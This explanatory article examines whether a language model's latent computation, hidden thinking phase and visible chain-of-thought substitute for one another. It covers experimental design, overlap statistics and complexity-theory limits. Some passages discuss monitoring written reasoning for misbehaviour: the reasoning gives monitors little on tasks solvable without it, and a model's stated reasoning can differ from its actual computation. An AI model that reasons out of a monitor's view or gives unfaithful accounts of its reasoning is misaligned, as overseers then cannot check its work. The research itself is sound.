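# Whether internal computation and written chain-of-thought replace each other in strong language models

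## Where a language model can do its reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that answers a question by writing text one small piece at a time. It can work out the problem through internal computation and write only the result. It can also write intermediate steps, either in a separate block before the answer, which the user often never sees, or in the answer itself. How far these methods can replace one another determines how much text the model has to write and how much of its work a person can check.

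### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on what it receives from the layer below. The numbers that the layers produce are called activations. Nearly all strong models are transformers, which have two main components. One processes information at each token's own position, and the other, attention, moves information between positions (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

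A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers, and it produces one new token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model on the result, so whatever the model has written becomes part of its input.

Information inside a transformer moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but it cannot move back down. If a high layer works out an intermediate result, the lower layers cannot use it unless the model writes it as a token. The token then enters at the bottom on the next pass, and every layer can build on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer has no other route from later layers to earlier ones, so any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text.

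Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds on how much sequential computation a model can do between one written token and the next. They counted elementary operations, such as a single addition, where each has to wait for the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 models at maximum input length, the longest chain is at most 4,490 operations in the smallest model and 11,662 in the largest. One step of reasoning may use many operations, so these figures can't be converted into a number of reasoning steps, but they show that the limit is finite and depends mostly on the architecture. Looped models, which pass their activations through the same layers several times before writing a token, have a higher limit, much as models with extra layers would. A model can do more sequential computation than this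 limit allows by writing out its reasoning, because each token takes another pass, which can build on the tokens already written.

### One sum in three places

The natural way to solve (4 + 5) × 3 is to add first, getting 9, and then multiply to get 27. The three places differ in where that 9 appears.

| Where the reasoning happens | What the model writes | Where the 9 is |
|---|---|---|
| Latent computation | "27" | Only in the activations |
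| Thinking phase | A separate block with "4 + 5 = 9, 9 × 3 = 27", then the answer "27" | In the separate block |
| Visible reasoning | "4 + 5 = 9, and 9 × 3 = 27, so the answer is 27" | In the answer |

Latent computation is work that the model does in its activations and never writes as text. Lindsey and colleagues traced it for this same calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave the model the expression as an unfinished line of code, and it correctly wrote 27. They then built a more readable approximation of the model and mapped how its internal features influenced one another. The features for "4 + 5" made the model more likely to write 9. When the context showed that a multiplication was still to come, these features also fed the 9 into the rest of the calculation.

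A map of this kind is a hypothesis about the real model, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They have stronger evidence for one example, in which the model answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they swapped its internal representation of Texas for that of California, it answered Sacramento, so the output depended on the unwritten step of identifying the state. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys many such studies of "implicit reasoning". In several of them, early layers find the linking fact and later layers use it, and the reasoning fails when the model has too few layers for the number of steps.

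The thinking phase is written text. In GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, one special marker opens an "analysis" channel and another opens a "final" channel, according to the blog post *What Is Reasoning*. Both channels contain the same kind of words, but software sends them to different places. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its current models, also describes the thinking block as generated content separate from the response. Users of those models get either a summary written by a different model or an empty block. OpenAI lets developers read the raw text of GPT-OSS, but tells them in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* not to show it to end users, since it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's instructions.

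Visible reasoning puts the same steps in the visible response instead of the thinking block. An intermediate result, such as a 9, has the same function in either place because it becomes input to later forward passes. Steps that the model writes in either place before its final answer are called chain-of-thought (CoT), and together they make up its written reasoning. A response with no written reasoning is a direct answer.

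A single response can contain written reasoning in both the thinking block and the answer. In an example from Anthropic, a model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In the thinking block, it works through Euclid's algorithm, a method of repeated division, and gets 21. It then starts the same algorithm again in the answer for the reader. The model already had the result before it wrote the second set of steps, so those steps probably didn't improve its accuracy.

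Latent computation, by contrast, is always present. To write "4 + 5 = 9", a model has to work out the 9 in a forward pass, so even the most detailed written solution consists of small pieces of latent computation with tokens between them. The amount of latent computation between one written step and the next can vary.

### From a prompting technique to trained behaviour

Visible reasoning came first. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before a question, and large models imitated them by writing out their own steps. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. On single-step problems it helped very little or did harm. The gain disappeared when they had the model write its steps after the answer. One would expect this from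 how the forward pass works, since later tokens cannot affect an answer the model has already written.

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce the same behaviour without worked examples. Developers then began to train models to do this with a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a long CoT followed by an answer, and is rewarded when the final answer is good. Korbak and colleagues note that nobody directly supervises the intermediate steps, and that training shapes them only through their contribution to the result. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and they usually write their CoT in a thinking phase.

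Training also affects how much a model gains from writing more. The reinforcement learning runs under a fixed limit on generated tokens, and *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that a model can internalize this limit and lose the ability to benefit from extra tokens later. So if a longer thinking phase does not help a model, the cause may be its training rather than the problem.

### What the thinking switch and the effort setting control

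Many products let the user turn off the thinking phase or set a thinking budget, which may be a cap in tokens or an effort level such as "low" or "high". These controls affect the text the model writes.

Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, has a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode that use the same weights and layers. When the user selects the non-thinking mode, the software inserts an empty thinking block at the start of the response (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026), and the model has learned from training examples to go straight to the answer. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a model trained in both modes can also answer from an unfinished thinking phase, which makes a cap on thinking tokens workable.

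Effort settings reach the model as text too. GPT-OSS's instructions contain a line such as "Reasoning: low", and Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* confirms that the company writes the effort value into the prompt. The model has learned in training to write more or less depending on the setting.

Effort levels are a rather imprecise tool for measurement. On Claude models, the effort level applies to the whole response, so lowering it can shorten the visible answer as well as the thinking. It guides the model without setting a limit, and Anthropic's hard limit covers the thinking and the answer together. *Reasoning*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, warns that GPT-5.6 models may write no thinking tokens on prompts they treat as easy, even at high effort. Explicit token budgets would be more precise, but Anthropic and Google have both deprecated them in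 favour of effort levels.

Users cannot turn off thinking in some of the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 5 accepts a request to disable it, but Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject the request, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects an effort setting of "none". Thinking can also be hidden while it is still on, so a Claude model may have written thousands of thinking tokens even when its response shows an empty thinking block.

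When the switch does turn off the thinking phase, latent computation continues, because each token of the answer still passes through every layer. The model loses the passes it would have used for thinking and the text it could have reused from them. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that a model may also move its reasoning steps into the ordinary answer, so turning thinking off does not guarantee a direct answer.

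### Two meanings of "internal reasoning"

The literature has no settled vocabulary for where a model reasons, and "internal reasoning" is the most confusing term. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses it for activity in the model's activations, while *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) also applies it to text in a hidden scratchpad that the final output leaves out. The "internal reasoning tokens" in OpenAI's developer guide are also text, which the company counts and charges for.

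Whether internal and external reasoning can substitute for each other is therefore two questions. The first is whether latent computation and written steps can replace each other. The second is whether the thinking phase can replace visible reasoning, both of which are written text.

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics* describes an experiment on the small model Qwen3-4B in which the prompt contained none, half or all of a solution written by another model. The more of the solution the prompt contained, the lower the paper's measure of activity in the activations, for both correct and incorrect answers. The paper concludes that the supplied steps substitute for internal computation. The result suggests that a model does less in its activations when it is given the steps, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem without them.

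*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), a study of questions about spatial relations in images, shows how easily an experiment can remove visible reasoning but leave hidden reasoning in place. It compared answers with visible reasoning to answers that the prompt asked for directly. Six of the models were closed commercial ones, and they still wrote hidden thinking tokens for between 51.7% and 100% of the "direct" queries, depending on the model and the set of questions. For these models, the study therefore compared a thinking phase followed by visible reasoning with a thinking phase alone. If the two conditions score alike, visible steps may be redundant once a model has a thinking phase, but we still don't know whether the activations could have produced the answers without written reasoning.

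### What depends on the answer

The two questions have different consequences for cost. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge for thinking tokens as output, whether or not the user sees them, and OpenAI says a problem usually takes a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Users can save those tokens if latent computation can replace written steps. But if the thinking phase only replaces visible reasoning, much of the text may have moved from one block to another at the same price.

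They also differ in how much a person can find out about how the model reached its answer. People can read a written CoT, and Korbak and colleagues propose that automated monitors read it for signs of intended misbehaviour. Activations are much harder to read. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that analysing them takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words, and reveals only a fraction of what the model computed.

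The case for monitoring a model's written reasoning is strongest on tasks the model cannot solve without it. *Ceiling of a Task* (He and Fan, 2026) calls a task serial if no fixed number of forward passes can solve it perfectly. The paper proves that on any serial task, replacing the written chain with something that does not depend on its content, such as a restatement of the question, lowers accuracy to what a fixed number of passes could reach. Showing that a particular problem is serial can require unproven assumptions. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a planning problem that shallow computation cannot solve if certain widely believed conjectures hold. On tasks that are not serial, a transformer can in principle get the answer without writing anything down, so a reader may learn little from its text.

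A written account can also differ from the computation behind the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations when it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

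## How to measure whether one kind of reasoning replaces another

Testing whether visible reasoning can replace a thinking phase takes four measurements: the model's accuracy with only a thinking phase, with only visible steps, with both, and with neither. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems with only a thinking phase and 70% with only visible steps. If it solves far fewer with direct answers, that would suggest visible steps can replace most of the thinking phase. If it also solves 70% with direct answers, the visible steps contribute nothing. Measuring accuracy with both shows whether the combination does better than the thinking phase alone.

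### The four conditions

The full experiment runs one model on the same problems under every combination of the thinking phase and visible reasoning. The table gives invented accuracies for this experiment.

| | No visible reasoning | Visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking phase off | Neither: 40% | Visible reasoning only: 70% |
| Thinking phase on | Thinking phase only: 80% | Both: 84% |

With neither kind of written reasoning, the model answers directly. With only the thinking phase, it reasons in a separate block and then writes just the result. The weights, scoring rules and sampling settings should be the same in every condition. The conditions will still differ in how much text the model writes, so a separate comparison under equal token limits is needed.

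Models do not always produce the kind of response a condition requires. It is safer to keep every response in its assigned condition, and report how many did not meet the requirement, than to delete the ones that did not. Lei and colleagues found that models with thinking turned off wrote visible reasoning least often on yes/no questions, more often on multiple-choice questions and most often on open-ended ones. Deleting those responses would leave the "neither" condition with a different mix of questions from the other three.

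### Gains, overlap and recovery

Let N, T, V and B stand for the accuracies with neither, with the thinking phase only, with visible reasoning only and with both.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the thinking phase | T − N | 80 − 40 = 40 points |
| Gain from visible reasoning | V − N | 70 − 40 = 30 points |
| Gain from both | B − N | 84 − 40 = 44 points |
| Overlap | (T − N) + (V − N) − (B − N) | 40 + 30 − 44 = 26 points |
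| Overlap ratio | Overlap ÷ the smaller separate gain | 26 ÷ 30 = 0.87 |
| Recovery fraction, thinking switched off | (V − N) ÷ (T − N) | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 |

The overlap ratio is the share of the gain from the less useful kind of reasoning that disappears when the model already has the more useful kind. Visible reasoning adds 30 points when the thinking phase is off but only 4 when it is on, so the ratio is 26/30, or 0.87. A ratio of 1 means the less useful kind is fully redundant and adds nothing once the model has the other. A ratio of 0 means each kind adds as much with the other as without it. A negative ratio means the two are complements, so each adds more when the other is present.

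The ratio can also exceed 1 if using both kinds of reasoning is worse than using the better one alone. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) applied the same four-way logic to reasoning in code and reasoning in natural-language comments. When they limited Grok 4.1, a model from xAI, to 30% of its usual tokens, it scored 90% with either kind alone and 80% with both. The ratio is above 1 in this case if each kind alone does better than no reasoning under the same limit.

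The ratio stops being useful when one of the separate gains is close to zero or negative. Dividing by a gain of one point turns small errors into huge ratios, and some gains are negative. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual characters, found a setting in which Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off than on. In such cases, the four accuracies are more informative than any ratio.

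The recovery fraction leaves out B, so it needs only three conditions. Its value depends on which kind of reasoning the researcher switches off. Visible reasoning recovers 75% of what the model loses without its thinking phase, while the thinking phase recovers 133% of what the model loses without visible reasoning.

Recovery can be high even when there is no overlap. On a harder set of problems, accuracy might be 20% with neither kind of reasoning, 50% with the thinking phase, 45% with visible reasoning and 75% with both. Visible reasoning recovers 25 of the 30 points that the thinking phase provides, or 83%, but the overlap is 30 + 25 − 55 = 0. Using visible reasoning instead of the thinking phase would lose only 5 points, but removing either one when both are in use would lose at least 25. An experiment with only the first three conditions cannot distinguish this case from one in which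 the two are redundant.

### Scores near the ceiling

In the original example, additive gains would require an accuracy of 40 + 40 + 30 = 110%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the gain from both is at most 60 points and the overlap is at least 10. The ratio would therefore be at least 0.33 even if the two kinds of reasoning worked in unrelated ways. In general, the overlap must be at least T + V − N − 100 whenever that number is positive.

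With strong models, the 100% limit on accuracy can force nearly all of the measured overlap. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 80 competition mathematics problems. The model solved 25.0% with thinking off, 97.5% with thinking on, and 91.3% with thinking off but its reasoning written in another field of the response. If the two gains were additive, accuracy with both kinds of reasoning would have to be 163.8%. Even if the model had solved every problem using both, the overlap ratio would be 0.96, and any lower score would raise it. Any result in this fourth condition would therefore have shown near-total overlap.

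Because of that overlap, having both kinds of reasoning adds almost nothing over having one on these problems. But the overlap arises because each kind alone is enough for almost all of them, and it may not extend to problems on which each often fails. The same caution applies when thinking appears to have no effect. *SyntaxBench* reports nearly identical scores for Gemma4-31B with thinking on and off on four tasks, and suggests that the thinking text adds no useful information there. But the model's scores were close to perfect on all four even without thinking, so thinking could not have raised them much.

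One way to reduce the problem is to measure gains in odds, which are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. An accuracy of 80% gives odds of 4, and an accuracy of 40% gives odds of 0.67. Odds have no upper limit. Going from 80% to 90% accuracy raises them from 4 to 9, and going from 90% to 99% raises them from 9 to 99.

In the example, the thinking phase multiplies the odds by 6 and visible reasoning multiplies them by 3.5. If each had the same effect whether or not the other was present, using both would multiply the odds by 21, bringing them to 14. That is an accuracy of 93.3%, which is possible because it is below 100%. The model's actual accuracy with both is 84%, or odds of 5.25, only 7.9 times the starting odds.

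Taking the natural logarithm turns these multiplications into additions, so the overlap formula works as before. The result is called the log-odds.

| Condition | Accuracy | Odds | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 | – |
| Thinking phase only | 80% | 4.00 | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| Visible reasoning only | 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Both | 84% | 5.25 | 1.66 | 2.06 |

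The overlap is 1.79 + 1.25 − 2.06 = 0.98, and dividing it by the smaller gain, 1.25, gives a ratio of about 0.78. So some of the original 0.87 came from the percentage scale, but most of the overlap remains.

The choice of scale can reverse the result. Suppose accuracy is 50% with neither kind of reasoning, 80% with each kind alone and 95% with both. In percentage points, the overlap is 30 + 30 − 45 = 15, so the two look like partial substitutes. In odds, each kind alone multiplies the starting value of 1 by 4. If the two effects simply multiplied, using both would give odds of 16, or 94.1% accuracy. The actual 95% is slightly higher, so the two now look like weak complements. Percentage points are better for deciding whether extra text is worth generating, because they show how many more problems are solved, while log-odds are better for comparing effects at different levels of difficulty.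 A conclusion is much safer if it holds on both scales.

Log-odds are infinite at 100% accuracy, and near 100% a single question can change them a lot. For example, 98 right answers out of 100 give odds of 49, while 99 give odds of 99. A better solution is to use problems that the model often gets wrong even with both kinds of reasoning.

### Equal averages can hide different solved questions

Averages don't show which questions a model got right. In the example with 100 questions, direct answers miss 60. The thinking phase fixes 40 of these and visible reasoning fixes 30, assuming that neither spoils an answer that was already right. If all 30 are among the 40, visible reasoning solves nothing that the thinking phase misses. If only 10 are among the 40, the model solves every question in at least one of the two conditions. In both cases, the average is 80% with the thinking phase and 70%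 with visible reasoning.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested Tencent's Hunyuan-7B on 541 prompts with instructions that software can check, such as writing exactly 100 words or using no commas. The model followed all the instructions in 63.40% of the prompts whether thinking was on or off. Yet the outcome differed on 23.5% of the prompts. Thinking helped on 11.8% and hurt on 11.6%.

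Some of these changes depended on the type of instruction. Senthil Kumar had sorted the instructions into groups using results from another model family, Qwen3. On Hunyuan-7B, thinking left the average pass rate unchanged, but it raised the rate by 10.6 points for instructions that require planning across the whole response, such as counting or coordinating its parts. It lowered the rate by 9.2 points for instructions about exact local form, where one stray character can cause a failure.

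However, changed outcomes can also be noise. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the US law school entrance exam, then tested them again with the answer choices shuffled. The small model DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B got 150 questions right only in the original order and 158 right only in the shuffled order. Nearly 30% of the outcomes changed, but accuracy only rose from 56.7% to 57.5%. Shuffling the choices does not give a model a new way to reason, so most of these changes probably happened because the model was unsure of its answers.

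If a model has probability p of solving a question, exactly one of two separate runs will solve it with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for a question the model solves half the time, and 18% for one it solves nine times out of ten. A comparison based on one run per condition will therefore show many changed outcomes even if the conditions are equivalent.

Repeated runs distinguish real differences between conditions from random variation. A researcher can run each question several times in every condition, estimate its success rate in each, and check whether outcomes differ more between conditions than between repeated runs of the same condition. Random variation also matters when counting the questions that at least one kind of reasoning solves, because two attempts usually solve more questions than one. The fair comparison is with the number solved in two attempts using the same kind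 of reasoning.

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) ran each of 198 graduate-level science questions 25 times per condition. For Gemini Flash 2.5, which has a built-in thinking phase, a "think step by step" prompt lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points compared with a prompt to answer directly. The share of questions it got right in all 25 runs fell by 13.1 points, a loss of reliability that a single run per question could not have revealed.

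With success rates for every question, one can also compute T + V − N − B for each question. The average of these values is the overall overlap, and their spread shows how much the overlap varies between questions. An overall overlap near zero could mean that the gains are additive on every question, or that the two kinds of reasoning are substitutes on half of the questions and complements on the other half.

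### How many questions it takes

The overlap is harder to measure than a single gain because it combines the errors of four accuracies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that researchers should quantify the precision of their evaluation results, and the invented example shows why this matters here. An accuracy p measured on n independent questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If each condition uses its own 100 questions, the variances add up:

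(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.84 × 0.16) ÷ 100 = 0.0074

The square root is 0.086, so the standard error is 8.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 17 points, so the overlap of 26 points could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 43. The gain from the thinking phase would be less uncertain, by about 12 points in each direction, because it involves only two conditions. Estimating the overlap to within 5 points would take about 1,150 questions per condition.

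Using the same questions in all four conditions usually helps, because some questions are hard in every condition and that shared difficulty cancels out. Suppose the model solves the same 40 questions in every condition, and the thinking phase lets it solve another 40. With visible reasoning instead, it solves 30 of those additional 40, and with both it solves all 40 plus 4 more. The overlap is still 26 points, but calculating it question by question reduces the uncertainty to about 10 points either way.

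Repeated runs reduce the error that comes from a model's inconsistency, but not the error that comes from the choice of questions. Running 198 questions 25 times produces 4,950 responses, which give a less precise estimate of the model's general performance on that type of question than responses to 4,950 different questions would.

### "No difference found" and "shown to be equivalent"

If visible reasoning is redundant once the model has a thinking phase, adding it should leave accuracy unchanged. A significance test that finds no difference does not show that the two accuracies are equal. In the example, adding visible reasoning to the thinking phase raises accuracy from 80% to 84%. With 100 separate questions in each condition, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −7 to +15 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes a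 gain of 15 points, which is half of what visible reasoning adds when thinking is off.

Ku's study shows how a small test can miss an effect. On a recent exam with 77 questions, turning off thinking lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 98.7% to 93.5%. The model answered four questions correctly only with thinking on, and none only with thinking off. If thinking made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight, so the result was not statistically significant. On the larger set of 1,037 questions, the split was 38 to 3, which chance can't reasonably explain.

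Showing equivalence requires a different test. The researcher first decides the largest difference that would not matter, then checks whether the data rule out a larger one in either direction. Ku chose 2 percentage points and compared three prompts with thinking on: a minimal one, one that prescribed detailed step-by-step reasoning, and one that allowed only the letter of the answer. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine comparisons between prompts, including separate ones for different types of question. An ordinary significance test had found no effect of the prompt on the two small models either, but they passed none of the equivalence comparisons because their results were too variable to establish that the prompts were equivalent.

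Showing that two conditions are equivalent within a narrow margin requires many questions. If accuracy is around 80% and each condition uses different questions, a 2-point margin requires more than 2,000 questions per condition, even if the two measured scores are identical.

### Latent computation is present in every condition

The four conditions turn the two kinds of written reasoning on and off, but none of them turns off latent computation, because a model needs it to write any token. Accuracy with neither kind of written reasoning therefore reflects what latent computation can do by itself, along with any remembered answers and lucky guesses.

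Latent computation may also change when thinking is turned on or off. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* measured how much the activations of Qwen3-4B changed as it answered graduate-level science questions. The measure was highest with thinking off, when the responses were shortest. Turning thinking on nearly tripled the length of the output and lowered the measure to the base model's level. The paper suggests that with thinking off, the model compresses its reasoning into fewer tokens. If so, the gain from thinking is the net effect of adding written steps while the model may do less in its activations for each token.

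For this reason, the four-condition experiment can show whether the thinking phase and visible reasoning replace each other, but not whether latent computation replaces either of them. To vary the amount of latent computation per token, researchers have to change the model, for example by adding layers or using a looped model. They can then use the same formulas, with "less latent computation" and "more latent computation" in place of one of the switches.

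The "neither" condition may also understate what latent computation can do. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats its own measurements without written reasoning as a lower bound, partly because giving short answers immediately may be unnatural for reasoning models. If the measured accuracy in this condition is too low, both separate gains and the overlap will be too large. If the model in the example could solve 50% of the problems without written reasoning instead of 40%, the gains would be 30 and 20 points, the overlap would be 16 and the ratio would fall from 0.87 to 0.80. Hidden or leftover written reasoning in this condition causes the opposite error.

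### What researchers have run so far

A literature search in December 2026 found no published experiment that properly tests a strong model under all four conditions, although one may exist. Several studies include part of the design.

Studies most often lack a comparison of prompts with thinking off. Ku tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 under three prompts with thinking on, but reports only one prompt with thinking off. With thinking on, GPT-5 scored 98.6% on the larger question set both when it could write only a letter and when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so visible reasoning did not improve its score. The study did not measure how much visible reasoning would help with thinking off. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation. With Grok-4.1's thinking on, a plain prompt beat a step-by-step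 prompt by 5.2 to 7.7 points at moderate temperature settings. The paper proposes that the two kinds of reasoning are redundant and interfere with each other, but comparing prompts with thinking on does not show whether visible reasoning would have helped with thinking off.

The study by Lei and colleagues has the opposite gap: it has no condition in which the model thinks first and then writes only the answer. They set six models to no thinking, which fully disabled it in five, and tried prompts ranging from "think step by step" to strict demands for the answer alone. With thinking on, they added no instruction.

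Other studies use different models for the missing conditions. Meincke and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts raised accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini Flash 2.0, which has no thinking phase in their study, but lowered it by 3.3 points for Gemini Flash 2.5, which does. This would be expected if built-in thinking and step-by-step prompting were substitutes, but the newer model also differs in its training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which studied the recall of facts, compared built-in thinking in some model families with step-by-step prompting in others. The paper acknowledges that this design cannot fully separate the effect of training a model to think from other differences between the families. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* asked every model for a single letter and tried a step-by-step prompt only on models without a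 thinking mode.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025) varied both reasoning effort and answer wordiness on GPT-5 models, using 46 questions from a university entrance exam. Raising the reasoning effort improved the score from 82.6 to 100 points, while changing the wordiness setting made little difference. But the wordiness setting controls the length of the explanation and does not turn visible reasoning off. A perfect score also leaves no room for further gains.

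The experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closest, with some version of all four conditions. But with thinking off and no request for reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol still wrote an average of 442 tokens per mathematics problem, so many of its responses were probably not direct answers. The researchers also tested both kinds of written reasoning together on only 47 of the 80 problems, with one run each. The model solved 44 of the 47 at high effort. In 38 of those runs, the reported number of thinking tokens was zero even though thinking was on, so most of the "both" condition contained only one kind of written reasoning.

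## Choosing problems: which ones need written steps

Whether a model seems to need written reasoning often depends on the choice of test problems. Direct answers will probably score about as well as answers after a thinking phase if every question asks for one well-known fact, but they may be little better than guesses if every question takes a hundred steps that each use the previous result. A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of question gives a result somewhere in between, depending mostly on the proportion of each.

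These questions differ in serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another however much of the work is done in parallel. A forward pass can do a lot of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence, and written reasoning removes that limit.

### Tracking five cups

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps two of them at a time and then asks for the final order.

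| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

A model that writes the order after every swap has to do only one swap at a time. It reads the last line, exchanges two letters and writes the next line. This works for any number of swaps, and the text grows in proportion to that number.

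To answer immediately, the model has to combine all the swaps in its activations. Their order matters, so counting them isn't enough. For example, doing the second swap in the table before the first would give C A B D E instead of B C A D E. The model could combine the swaps in pairs rather than one by one, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number of pieces, so 64 swaps take six rounds and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly, but with enough swaps it exceeds any fixed number of layers.

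The length of a worked solution is a poor guide to serial depth. If someone turns a dial with 60 positions n times, a written solution could list the position after every turn and would be as long as the one for the cups. But unlike in the cups problem, the order of the turns makes no difference, so the model can add them all up in parallel and take the remainder after dividing by 60.

### What the theorems establish

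Theorists study the limits of a forward pass by comparing it with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is how many gates it has. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through, one after another, on its way to the output. Theorists sort problems into complexity classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length, n. "Polynomial" below means growing no faster than some fixed power of n.

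| Class | Problems that can be solved with |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, built from AND, OR and NOT gates |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates, which make counting possible |
| NC¹ | Circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows like the logarithm of n |
| L | A computer whose working memory grows like the logarithm of n |
| P | A computer running for polynomial time |
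| P/poly | Circuits of polynomial size and any depth, with a different circuit allowed for each input length |

Under the usual technical conditions, each class contains the ones above it. The dial problem is in TC⁰. The cup problem is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if fixed-depth circuits with majority gates could solve it, they could solve everything in NC¹.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can solve. They assumed that the model's numerical precision grows logarithmically with the input length n. Earlier work had shown that such a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it writes no intermediate steps. A logarithmic number of steps adds little, because the transformer still can't solve problems outside L. A number of steps proportional to n makes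 it significantly more capable on sequential problems such as the cups. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) restates the result.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two school mathematics tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They constructed constant-size transformers that solve both by writing out the derivation in ordinary mathematical notation. Assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, they also showed that a fixed-depth transformer cannot give the answers directly for all input lengths unless its size grows faster than any polynomial.

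*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes lower precision, with a fixed number of bits for each number regardless of input length. Without written steps, such a transformer is limited to AC⁰. With T steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, roughly because it can write down the output of one gate at a time and look up earlier outputs. With polynomially many steps, it can therefore solve any problem in P/poly.

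All of these results concern models with a fixed number of layers. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length. Transformers with this depth can track any system with a fixed number of states, such as the 120 possible orders of five cups. They can also decide whether two points in a network are connected, which underlies much multi-step reasoning. Under standard conjectures, fixed-depth transformers can do neither. Logarithmic depth is enough for the cups because each extra round of the pairing method doubles the number of swaps the model can handle.

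### The unproved assumption

At constant precision, a forward pass provably cannot track the cups, because the problem is known to lie outside AC⁰. At logarithmic precision, this claim depends on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) described as widely believed but unproved.

AI systems have since settled many old questions in complexity theory, but the best-known of these results leave this one open. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, lists a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory among the results in OpenAI's October release. That result concerns L and its randomised versions. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explains that the proof supplies no technique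 for separating traditional classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹.

An OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication also contained a new lower bound for Boolean circuits, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). A circuit that checks whether all items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. This bound applies to the circuit's size, not its depth. A fixed-depth circuit can do the check by comparing every pair at once, so the problem is in TC⁰.

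The wide belief that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ is weaker support than it used to be. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, was also widely believed, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted it. If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, some fixed-depth transformer-like circuit could track any number of cups directly. Current models would not gain that ability, because training might not find the circuit.

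### How many steps fit into one pass

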